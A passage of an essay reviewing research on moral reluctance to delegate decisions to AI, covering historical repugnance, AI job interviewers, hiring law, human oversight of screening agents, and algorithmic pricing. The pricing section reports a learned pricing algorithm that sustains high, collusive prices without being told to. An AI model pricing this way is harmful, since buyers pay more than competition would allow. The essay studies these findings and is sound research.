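Repugnance can grow as well as fade. Lending money at interest was once widely repugnant and is now ordinary in most of the world, although many interpretations of Islamic law still forbid it. Indentured servitude was once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage to America, but it has become repugnant, and today a person may not sell herself into it even if she wants to. The habit model cannot explain this change, because long practice in servitude should have made a society more comfortable with it.

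It is unclear whether opinion or practice changes first. The abstract of Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* suggests that repugnance can last very long, but that institutions can change fairly quickly once it shifts. *Repugnance is Repugnant*, a 2007 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied that feelings themselves can change quickly when the status quo does. One of Roth's examples partly supports the reply. A Massachusetts court ended the state's ban on gay marriage while the public was still arguing about it, and the political fight continued afterwards. Firms that introduce hiring agents early may make them acceptable if opinion tends to follow practice, but will mostly get complaints if practice has to wait for opinion.

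Roth also quotes a participant in a discussion among transplant specialists about paying people for kidneys. The participant thought almost everyone felt repugnance for the first ten seconds, and that after more thought some people came to accept a market while others stayed opposed for deeper reasons. Repetition could plausibly wear down the ten-second reaction, but is much less likely to change an objection that somebody has thought through. The occupation ratings in Friis and Riley's survey may mix the two kinds of reluctance, since respondents read a short job description and answered at once.

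People sometimes avoid repugnance by changing the transaction. Paying for a kidney is illegal in the United States, but two patients whose willing donors don't match them can swap donors. Roth helped organise such exchanges in New England, and they aroused almost no objection. Letting an agent schedule interviews but not reject anyone might be a similar change.

### Life insurance, which people came to accept

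In the early 19th century, few Americans would buy life insurance. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, drawing on Viviana Zelizer's *Morals and Markets* (1979), describes critics who thought it wrong to make a man's life the subject of a bargain. Wives were among the strongest opponents, and many regarded the payout as "blood money". But prominent clergymen endorsed life insurance, and Murphy (2010), in *Investing in Life*, argues that earlier scholars exaggerated the clergy's opposition.

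Sales then grew rapidly. Murphy puts the total value of policies in force at about $600,000 in 1830, just under $5 million in 1840 and nearly $100 million in 1850. By 1871 it was $2 billion.

Habit can't have started the spread of life insurance, because hardly anybody had a policy to get used to. Murphy credits changes in the law and in the companies. In 1840 New York allowed a wife to insure her husband's life and protected the payout from his creditors. New mutual companies, which shared their profits with policyholders, needed many customers and sent out agents to find them. Zelizer puts more weight on what the agents told people. They stopped talking about finance, presented a policy as a father's duty, and accused men who refused of selfishness towards their widows.

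People also needed insurance more. A farmer's widow could keep the farm going, but the widow of a man who worked for wages in a city had nothing to replace his income. Under the rule for delegating, the gain rose while the sellers' new description of the product reduced the moral discomfort. Habit and visible results may have helped later. During the Civil War, companies earned goodwill each time they paid out on a dead soldier's policy.

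The repugnance toward life insurance never went away completely. Insurance on small children still raises questions about motives, and Roth describes lasting hostility to investors who buy the policies of elderly or dying strangers and profit from their deaths. Americans accepted life insurance with limits on who could benefit. They might likewise accept a hiring agent that only enforces rules set by others, the role in which Nyilasy and colleagues found AI popular.

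### Genetically modified food, where resistance lasted

*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reported that 64% of a representative sample of Americans opposed genetic modification of food, and that 71% of those opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that 81.3% of opponents in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France would ban it regardless.

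The American figure rose by about ten points, but this doesn't prove that anybody's views hardened. Both percentages cover only opponents, so the figure could also have risen because milder opponents lost interest, leaving firm ones as a larger share of the group.

Critics have also questioned whether such opposition is absolute. *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025) reprints the survey question, which asked about a ban "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". People can agree with that wording while believing that the risks are large. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the earlier survey and found that perceived harm predicted the "absolute" opponents' moral judgements far better than disgust did. If they are right, some of this resistance is unresolved doubt about performance.

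Eating genetically modified food seems to have had little effect on Americans' opinion of it. Most Americans had probably eaten genetically modified ingredients for years by October 2019, when a Pew survey found that 51% thought such foods were worse for their health than other foods. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020), which reposts Pew's summary, opinion had become more negative between 2016 and 2018 and then levelled off. Many people may not have known what they were eating, and using something unknowingly may not make people less reluctant to use it. The same could be true of applicants whose files an AI agent has screened without their knowledge.

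Europe is a different case, because most Europeans never began eating genetically modified food. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), 25% of people who had heard of at least one food safety topic named genetically modified ingredients among their main concerns. The figure in 2019 was 27%, according to ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019). ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, read this as indifference. The campaign group GMWatch replied, in *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*, that Europeans worry little because shops sell little of the food. GMWatch has a point, since people rarely list a risk they don't expect to meet. The low figure would therefore be a poor guide to how Europeans would react if shops sold more of it.

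Inbar and colleagues also found that opponents who would ban the food no matter what were less willing to eat it than other opponents. This is a general problem with relying on habit to reduce reluctance, because the people with the strongest objections are the least likely to start and so don't get used to it.

### Driverless cars, where riders differ from non-riders

Robotaxis are the closest of these cases to an AI agent, since the passenger hands over every decision about the driving. J.D. Power (2024), a consumer research firm, reported that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 20% of the general population who had not. Among people who had never ridden in one but lived in a city where robotaxis operate, 34% were confident.

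Experience probably doesn't explain the whole 56-point gap, because many riders were already enthusiasts. ITS Digest reported that in the firm's 2023 survey, 51% of riders already had high trust and kept it, while 47% gained trust during a ride. If about half of riders trusted the cars beforehand, compared with a fifth of people who had never ridden in one, then about 30 of the 56 points come from who chose to ride. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys that worded the question differently.

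The other half of the riders seem to have changed their minds within a ride, which is too soon for repetition to have had much effect. More likely, they saw that the car drove well. Fear of a crash is a doubt about performance, and a smooth ride is good evidence against it. People who only live near robotaxis could have seen some of this evidence too, though cities with robotaxis may also have more residents who like new technology.

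Surveys of riders leave out people who share the road with self-driving cars without having agreed to it. In 2023, only 27% of non-riders were comfortable sharing the road with them, according to J.D. Power. Like the applicants in the hiring example, non-riders bear some of the consequences of someone else's choice and gain less from it. J.D. Power's 2026 survey covers six cities and asks more about the first ride. To find out whether riding makes people more comfortable or whether enthusiasts are just more likely to ride, the firm would also need to question the same people before their first ride.

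### Attitudes to AI over time

In one repeated survey, Americans became more opposed to building advanced AI as chatbots spread, which suggests that exposure alone does not make people comfortable with AI. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, questioned 1,232 adults in late 2021 and another 1,169 in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences.

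These questions concern what companies should be allowed to build, and a person can want a ban on superhuman AI while letting an agent book her flights. By contrast, in experiments on whether people would rely on an AI themselves, Li and colleagues found that reluctance was shrinking. But the firms in VentureBeat's surveys were warier of unreviewed changes by agents in August 2026 than in July, although habit should have made them less wary.

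None of these surveys can show whether any individual got used to AI, because Anthis and colleagues excluded earlier participants from later rounds, and VentureBeat's two groups of respondents also differed. The average could stay the same even if many people became comfortable and as many became alarmed.

No published study appears to have repeatedly measured the same people's moral objections while they used an AI agent. The moralization study comes closest, since it recorded objections and later observed AI use. Cao and colleagues followed workers' use closely but did not measure moral objections, and Anthropic's records cover what people did but not why.

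To test this directly, researchers could assign managers at random to delegate decisions with some moral weight for several months. They would ask each manager how much pay she would give up to make the decisions herself, at the start, middle and end of that period and again after a month without the agent. They would have to keep the results of the decisions from her throughout, or they couldn't separate the effect of habit from the effect of learning how well the agent decides. Withholding results would be hard to justify if the decisions were real, because somebody ought to notice if the agent is rejecting the wrong people. The managers with the strongest objections would probably decline to take part.

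## Hiring

Hiring is a more serious moral matter than most of the tasks in the studies of experience and habit, and firms already delegate much of it to machines. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of American personnel managers in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. They also cite a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which more than 90% of those whose firms had recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, even though 88% agreed that firms lose qualified people whose CVs don't match the job description exactly.

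Hiring has three stages. In sourcing and screening, the firm finds candidates and decides which applications go further. It then interviews candidates to learn what isn't on their CVs, and finally decides who gets an offer. The firm buys the AI system, the recruiter uses it, and the applicant is affected by the result.

For most applicants, the final decision comes at the screening stage. If an AI agent rejects 280 of a manager's 300 applicants, it has made the final decision about those 280 people, however carefully she chooses among the other 20.

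Firms seem to object least to AI in hiring. Recruiters mostly doubt that it does the work well, and applicants object most to a process in which no human decides.

### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

Maurer (2026), in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, counts AI interviewers among the fastest-growing categories of workplace technology. The largest test of them took place at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for big American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The firm received about 70,000 applications during the experiment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports that 67,056 were eligible and that 53,660 of those were assigned a human or AI interviewer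 without a choice.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe the procedure in an earlier version of the paper. The agent spoke to applicants by phone, told them at once that it was an AI, and explained that a human recruiter would review the conversation and make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

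The AI group did better on every main outcome:

| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later, so the gain in retention came from more offers and more people turning up for work. The 2026 version also reports that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

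The AI did this even though applicants ended 5% of its interviews because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical failures in 7%. The comparison includes everyone assigned to each group, so the AI's results already reflect these failures. One likely reason for its success is consistency. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of those led by humans.

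After the experiment, the firm asked 173 recruiters to predict the results. Of these, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse and 48% expected lower retention. Most had already reviewed AI interviews, so many of the doubters had some experience with them. But a recruiter sees her own cases, not the averages for each group, so a difference of ten offers per 1,000 applicants is very hard to notice. Some may also have hoped the AI would do badly, since only 12% expected its effect on them to be generally positive.

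Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI, with a job at stake. This revealed preference is evidence against the idea that people recoil from AI in hiring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

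Convenience probably explains much of the preference for the AI interviewer, which was available at any hour, including straight after applicants received the invitation. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who walked into a recruitment office. Remote applicants who didn't answer the invitation in time also got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Since they were already on the phone with the AI, some may well have chosen it just to get the interview over with. In the office, a recruiter asked applicants to choose in person, so 69% is probably the better guide to how people felt about the two interviewers.

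Applicants may also have feared a biased human. In a survey after the interviews, 6.0% of those interviewed by a human reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the figure for human interviewers comes from about 20 complaints. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists perceived fairness, a standardised process and convenience as possible reasons for choosing the AI, but these are the researchers' suggestions, not reasons applicants gave.

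General attitudes to AI mattered surprisingly little. Among survey respondents who expected AI to be good for them at work, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them.

The main limit on the 78% figure is that nobody in the experiment could choose an AI to make the decision. A human decided every case, and the firm told applicants so. The applicants delegated only a conversation, so the result shows that most of them had little objection to an AI collecting information about them, at least when it saved them time.

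When given a choice, 22% of applicants chose a human interviewer, while 5% of AI interviews ended in a refusal. The two figures have different bases, but they suggest that most people who would have preferred a human put up with the AI when they had no choice. A firm that looked only at refusals would underestimate how many applicants minded.

### The choice as a signal to employers

Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human, with 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for reasoning and 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language. An employer can therefore learn something about applicants from their choice.

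Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants are strong, and that 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI. Overall, 78% choose it. Of the applicants who choose the AI, 45% are strong, compared with 68% of those who choose the human. An employer who knows this will think better of an applicant who asks for a human, even before the interview. The real difference in test scores was much smaller than this example implies.

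Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built on data from the same experiment. If employers ignore which interviewer an applicant chose, applicants gain, because each can pick the one that makes them look better, and firms make more weak matches. If employers use the choice and applicants don't know it, firms and strong applicants gain while weak applicants lose. If everybody understands what the choice reveals, firms and strong applicants still gain a little, but weak applicants do worse than if the firm assigned interviewers at random.

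The 78% is less stable than it seems, because the applicants in the Philippines had little reason to suspect that their choice could count against them. If employers began to judge applicants by this choice and word got round, some people would choose the interviewer they thought would help them make a good impression rather than the one they preferred. Offering an opt-out may also fail to settle moral objections, because the people who need it may worry about how using it will make them look.

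### When the algorithm makes the decision

In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) had workers choose whether an algorithm or another participant acting as manager would make a hiring decision. They paid 744 Americans, recruited online, to work on puzzles: pattern-matching, counting zeros in a grid, and a "job task" that mixed the two. The algorithm or manager then chose which of two workers to hire, and the hired worker could earn an extra 50 pence.

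The algorithm predicted each worker's score on the job task with a simple formula:

$$\text{job task} = 2.6 + 0.33\,T_1 + 0.39\,T_2 - 0.35\,\text{Male}$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the scores on the first two tasks. The last term appears because women did better on the job task than men with the same earlier scores, so a man needed about one more correct answer on the first task to rank equally with a woman. The algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the managers.

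Forty-seven percent of the workers chose the algorithm. When the researchers removed gender from the formula and told workers so, 59% did. Showing workers the formula made no significant difference.

Dargnies and colleagues call the 53% of workers who preferred a manager algorithm-averse, but much of that preference may have come from beliefs about who was more likely to hire them. Exactly one worker in each pair gets the job, so the average chance is 50% whoever decides. A more accurate judge helps good workers and hurts weak ones, so someone who thinks she did badly should prefer the less accurate judge. Workers who were more confident in their performance did choose the algorithm more often. Men who believed that managers favoured men more than the algorithm did were more likely to choose a manager, as were women who believed that managers favoured women more than the algorithm did.

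Managers earned £2 if their hire turned out to be the better worker, so the average manager who refused the algorithm gave up about 22 pence (11% of £2). Only 34% delegated at first. After learning how well they had chosen, 50% did, and the increase came from managers who would do better with the algorithm. The managers' reluctance came largely from overrating their own judgment and so doubting that the algorithm would choose better than they did. The stakes were tiny, though, and none of the managers had to face a rejected worker.

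Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, studied how the evaluator affects whether people apply. Participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to enter it in a contest for money or take a safe payment. They made this decision for each of four evaluators, which were a human, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human. Compared with human evaluation, ChatGPT alone lowered the share who applied by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Applications also fell when humans and ChatGPT evaluated applications together.

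Most of the fall in applications came from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. The women in that group received the best scores from ChatGPT but still applied least often. So the arrangement put off people who would have done well under it, and hiding applicants' gender from the evaluator did not lead more of them to apply.

### What a human decision is worth to job seekers

Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems differed at random in who decided, in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a system's chance of being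 chosen:

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, compared with AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human decides after AI screening, compared with AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
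| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents saw each system's error rate and still wanted a human at any given rate, so their preference was not simply doubt about performance. If they had wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes, the preference should have been stronger for systems that made more of them. The human's advantage was 29 points when systems wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified people and 24 points at 30%. Respondents did not value an appeal more at higher error rates either. Some may have disbelieved the figures, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the employer was careful.

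Greater accuracy could offset the objection, however. On average, respondents found an AI deciding alone with 10% wrongful rejections about as appealing as a human decision-maker with 30%. The moral cost $m$ is therefore large but finite for the typical job seeker.

The table also shows that respondents valued a human who decides after AI screening only three points less than one who decides after AI suggestions. Yet under AI screening, no human sees the applications that the AI rejects. People seem to want a human near the end of the process but pay little attention to whether that human would see their own application.

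### Explaining the gap

In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Wang and colleagues, a majority of Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and roughly two in three said they would rather not apply for a job if AI had any part in the decision. These results are hard to reconcile with the 78% in the Philippines. The gap could come from the difference between what people say and what they choose, the stage of hiring, or the country and kind of job.

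There is some support for the first explanation. Two-thirds of Americans told Pew that they would not want to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but in Irlenbusch and colleagues' paid experiment the share who applied fell by less than five points. Wang and colleagues found a slight gap of the same kind in their survey, where respondents rated their intention to apply to employers using AI at 3.24 out of 5 and the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. People apply through procedures they dislike because they need the work.

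But reluctance can persist even when the stakes are real. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps. A one-way interview, in which applicants record answers to on-screen questions with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued by 53% compared with applicants who faced no interview. A live online interview cut it by 20%. Highly qualified applicants left too, and women were less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews. In a separate experiment with hypothetical scenarios, people thought recorded interviews meant more competition and a less fair process.

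A recorded interview is not an AI agent, and the fall measures dislike of speaking without getting a reply. The AI agent in the Philippines did reply. *Better Together* (2025) reports that only about a quarter of applicants for real jobs completed an AI interview when invited. But the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and there was no comparison group who had to talk to a human for as long, so the low completion rate can't be attributed to AI.

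| Study | Setting | What the AI or system did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Real customer-service jobs, Philippines | Interviewed; a human decided | 78% chose the AI |
| Avery and colleagues | Real technology jobs, United States | Recorded answers with no interviewer | 53% fewer continued |
| Dargnies and colleagues | Paid online tasks, United States | Decided | 47% of workers chose the algorithm |
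| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Paid online contest | Decided or advised | About 3 to 5 points fewer applied when ChatGPT evaluated alone |
| Wang and colleagues | Imaginary choices, United States | Decided, screened or advised | A human decision added about 27 points |

The stage at which the AI is used probably explains the largest part of the gap. The best evidence is Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the same people in the same country judged every arrangement. Whether a human decided made a difference of 27 points, while what the AI did beforehand made a difference of three. Applicants in the Philippines had the favourable arrangement, in which an AI asked the questions and a human decided. The main evidence against this explanation is Irlenbusch and colleagues' finding that giving a human the final say did not bring applications back to the level for human evaluation alone.

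None of these studies varied the country or the job, so that explanation is untested. The Philippine jobs were entry-level posts in an industry that recruits constantly, and a rejected applicant could try another firm within days. Chicago Booth reports that Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. Someone with one chance at a senior post may feel quite differently about being interviewed by an AI.

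### How the law requires a human

European law backs the applicant's objection with a procedure that firms must follow. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but people who consent can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. Greater accuracy does not exempt a system, so the right is a matter of principle.

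The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them, including by disregarding or reversing their output. Article 26 requires employers who use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so employers should check which date is in force.

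New York City took a third approach with Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools and a notice telling candidates how to request an alternative process. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the rules don't require employers to offer one.

Article 22 gives the applicant a right to invoke, while the AI Act places oversight duties on the system's maker and the employer. New York's law relies on the audit, which the job seekers in the survey valued least.

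In the rule for delegating, an applicant's objection counts only if it affects the decision-maker. The law changes that by adding the cost of a human's time to $C_A$, whether or not the manager feels any discomfort. The amount depends on what the human has to do. Because Article 22 covers only *solely* automated decisions, a firm has an incentive to put a person's name on each decision and let that person do as little as possible.

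### Whether a human signature is a real check

To check the agent properly, the manager would have to read its 280 rejections at twelve minutes each, which takes 56 hours, or $2,800 of her time. Adding $100 for the agent and $200 for reading the 20 remaining files brings the total to $3,100, more than the $3,000 it would cost to read all 300 files without an agent. If she spends ten seconds on each rejection, the checking takes 47 minutes and costs about $40. Any firm that delegates to save money will be strongly tempted to choose the ten-second check.

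Evidence from other settings suggests that quick approval catches few problems. The paid testers who worked with Claude Code let most of the dangerous commands through, and let more through as a session went on. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which adding a human made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study of recruiters who were more influenced by algorithmic recommendations than they admitted.

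Reviewers who step in can also make hiring decisions worse. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite evidence that hiring managers who overruled automated recommendations tended to recruit less productive workers. So a human check can fail because the reviewer approves everything or because she overrules the wrong recommendations, and a firm would need a different remedy for each problem.

The recruiters in the Philippines seem to have exercised real judgement. They gave AI interviews higher scores on average, but relied less on those scores when making offers and more on the language test. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about nine percentage points when a recruiter had conducted the interview herself, and by about four when the AI had conducted it. With statistical controls the gap was smaller, at ten points against seven.

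It helped that the AI agent gave recruiters no verdict to approve. It gathered information, and they worked from the recording, the transcript and the test scores. Firms that want people to really make the decision could copy this, though they would give up most of the saving. Among remote applicants who went on to start the job, the AI reached people faster, but the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took 22 days with an AI interview and 19 with a human one.

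A quicker check is to read a random sample of the rejections. If 28 of the agent's 280 rejections are mistakes, a manager who spends six hours reading 30 rejections will almost certainly find at least one mistake, and on average three. She will then know that the agent has a problem, but this won't help the other 25 wrongly rejected applicants unless she also reads the rest.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service that covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The system treated groups equally overall, but the audit found disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one group. Even a recruiter who read every file carefully could have missed these disparities, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. However, a rejected applicant can't use such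 an audit to have her own file read again.

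## Pricing

Companies let software set prices long before they used it to reject job applicants. Airlines have priced tickets this way for decades, and *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 study in which about a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products appeared to use pricing algorithms.

A pricing manager has less reason to feel moral discomfort than the manager with 300 applications. She rarely meets the people who pay, and a price that is slightly too high costs each of them little. Buyers may object more strongly, but they often can't tell who or what chose the price.

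### An experiment with competing firms

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, the economists Hans-Theo Normann, Nina Rulié, Olaf Stypa and Tobias Werner studied the sellers' side. They had 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam act as firms. In each market, two firms sold the same product, which cost nothing to make, to 60 simulated buyers. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 in every round. The buyers all went to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal, and none would pay more than 4.

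| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 30 × 4 = 120 | 30 × 4 = 120 |
| 3 | 4 | 60 × 3 = 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 30 × 1 = 30 |

The firms do best together if both charge 4, but each is then tempted to drop to 3, take all 60 buyers and earn 180 instead of 120. Undercutting also raises a firm's earnings at a price of 3, from 90 to 120, but not at 2, where the firm earns 60 either way. In a single round, competition should therefore push the price down to 2 or less.

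Firms that meet repeatedly can do better, because each can punish the other for undercutting. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, so participants never knew when a game would end. They played five games, and the researchers reshuffled the pairs between games.

Some participants could use an algorithm that had learned to set prices by competing with other algorithms in simulations. It had learned a rule that keeps prices high, though nobody had instructed it to do so. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If either firm charges anything else, it charges 1 until both have charged 1 in the same round, and then it returns to 4.

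Undercutting this algorithm is unprofitable. A firm that charges 3 earns 180, and if it then matches the algorithm's price of 1 to restore cooperation, it earns 30 in the next round. Its total of 210 is less than the 240 it would have earned by charging 4 in both rounds.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 100. The first group set all prices themselves. The second could delegate pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take back control until the game ended. The third could have the algorithm suggest a price in every round and could override it. The researchers told the second and third groups that the algorithm aimed to maximise their long-run profit, showed them what earlier players had earned with and without it, and let them practise against it.

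### Why participants gave up the algorithm

Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. Use was 29 percentage points higher when participants could override it, which extends Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about forecasts to a competitive market. But use declined in both groups, by about five points per game under full delegation and about two points with an override.

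The algorithm also failed to keep prices high. The figures below are for the lower of the two firms' prices, which is what buyers paid:

| Group | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 0.64 higher than without the algorithm | 0.40 lower |
| Algorithm with override available | 0.43 lower | 0.90 lower |

People without the algorithm gradually learned to cooperate. Under full delegation, firms always charged 4 when both used the algorithm, but in about half of the markets only one firm did. In 44 of those 127 markets, the human rival undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to make it resume cooperating, and then undercut it again.

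Someone who did this consistently averaged 105 a round when he could have earned 120. It cost the participant who had delegated 105 a round, because she earned nothing in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 15. These people had practised against the algorithm and seen that cooperating with it paid better, so Normann and colleagues think they cared more about beating their opponent than about the money.

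On average, delegating was still the better choice. Participants who delegated earned 57 a round against a rival who set his own prices, compared with 50 for those who set prices themselves. Against a rival who delegated, they earned 120, compared with 95. But participants saw only their own games, and 59% of those who delegated against a human in the first game earned less than the average for two humans playing each other. Seeing a rival earn up to two-thirds more may also have discouraged them from delegating.

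The override made participants more willing to accept the algorithm, but it also removed most of the algorithm's value. When the algorithm suggested a price of 1 to punish undercutting, participants charged more than that 32% to 43% of the time. They may have been trying to get the price back up, but the algorithm would not suggest 4 again until both firms had charged 1, so they prolonged the punishment, in one case to 21 rounds. When both firms used the algorithm with an override, each earned about 69 a round, no more than the 70 that firms earned when neither used it.

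Moral discomfort explains none of this decline. The instructions were neutral and did not label any pricing choice as ethical or unethical. The buyers were software, so nobody lost money when the price stayed at 4. Participants delegated less because rivals exploited the algorithm or because its suggestions seemed to be losing them money. In a real industry, an observer who saw only the adoption figures could easily mistake a similar decline for growing moral reluctance.

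With real buyers, the moral cost $m$ could be positive or negative. A manager might feel bad about charging 4 when competition would have brought the price down to 2. Or she might find it easier to let an algorithm overcharge people than to do it herself, just as participants in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues found it easier to delegate dishonest reports than to make them. An instruction to maximise long-run profit is vague in the same way as the dial in those experiments. Normann and colleagues leave open how a moral framing would affect delegation.

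Laboratory experiments may also overstate how quickly firms give up. The researchers cite a study of German petrol stations in two-station markets. Profit margins were significantly higher when both stations used pricing algorithms, but about the same as under human pricing when only one did. Competing firms often buy their software from the same supplier, which makes it more likely that both will have it. California legislators have responded to that risk with a law on "common pricing algorithms", which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

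### What buyers consider unfair

Buyers had firm views about fair prices before algorithms set any. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver about short scenarios by telephone. Most (82%) called it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, but 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a higher wholesale price for lettuce. The researchers concluded that people think buyers are entitled to the usual terms and sellers to their usual profit. By this standard, a seller may raise prices to protect that profit, but not just because buyers have become easier to exploit.

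In another of their scenarios, a landlord learns that his tenant has taken a job near the house and so is unlikely to move, and he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. 91% of respondents called the increase unfair. Without an algorithm, the landlord used a fact about one person to estimate how much she would pay, which is what critics accuse online sellers of doing to millions of people.

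More recent surveys suggest that an old complaint about unfair pricing now extends to online shops. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, surveyed two representative Dutch samples of about 1,200 people each. A vast majority considered it unfair for online shops to charge people different prices and thought it should be banned. But some pricing strategies that companies had used for decades were almost as unpopular.

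A survey like this can't separate dislike of the algorithm from dislike of the price difference. To do that, researchers have to keep the prices the same and change who sets them. CU Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes a study in which more than 350 participants read that an insurer varied its prices by age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some read that a sales manager set the prices, and others that an algorithm did. Participants thought the practice was fairer when the algorithm set the prices, and they felt less judged by a machine than by a person. This gap in perceived fairness shrank for more ordinary kinds of price difference.

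BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?* reports an analysis of nearly 900 tweets and four experiments, in which people often viewed travel prices more favourably when an algorithm set them, because they thought it was unbiased and not trying to take advantage of them. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people trust AI to enforce rules for much the same reason. That trust is less deserved in pricing, since the seller chooses what the algorithm maximises.

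Buyers are less tolerant of pricing algorithms when they can't see how they work. In *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms* (2025), 600 fans of English Premier League football rated pricing algorithms designed by people as significantly fairer than AI-driven ones, largely because the human-designed algorithms seemed more transparent. Sellers could reduce this objection by explaining their prices, so it may not be a matter of principle.

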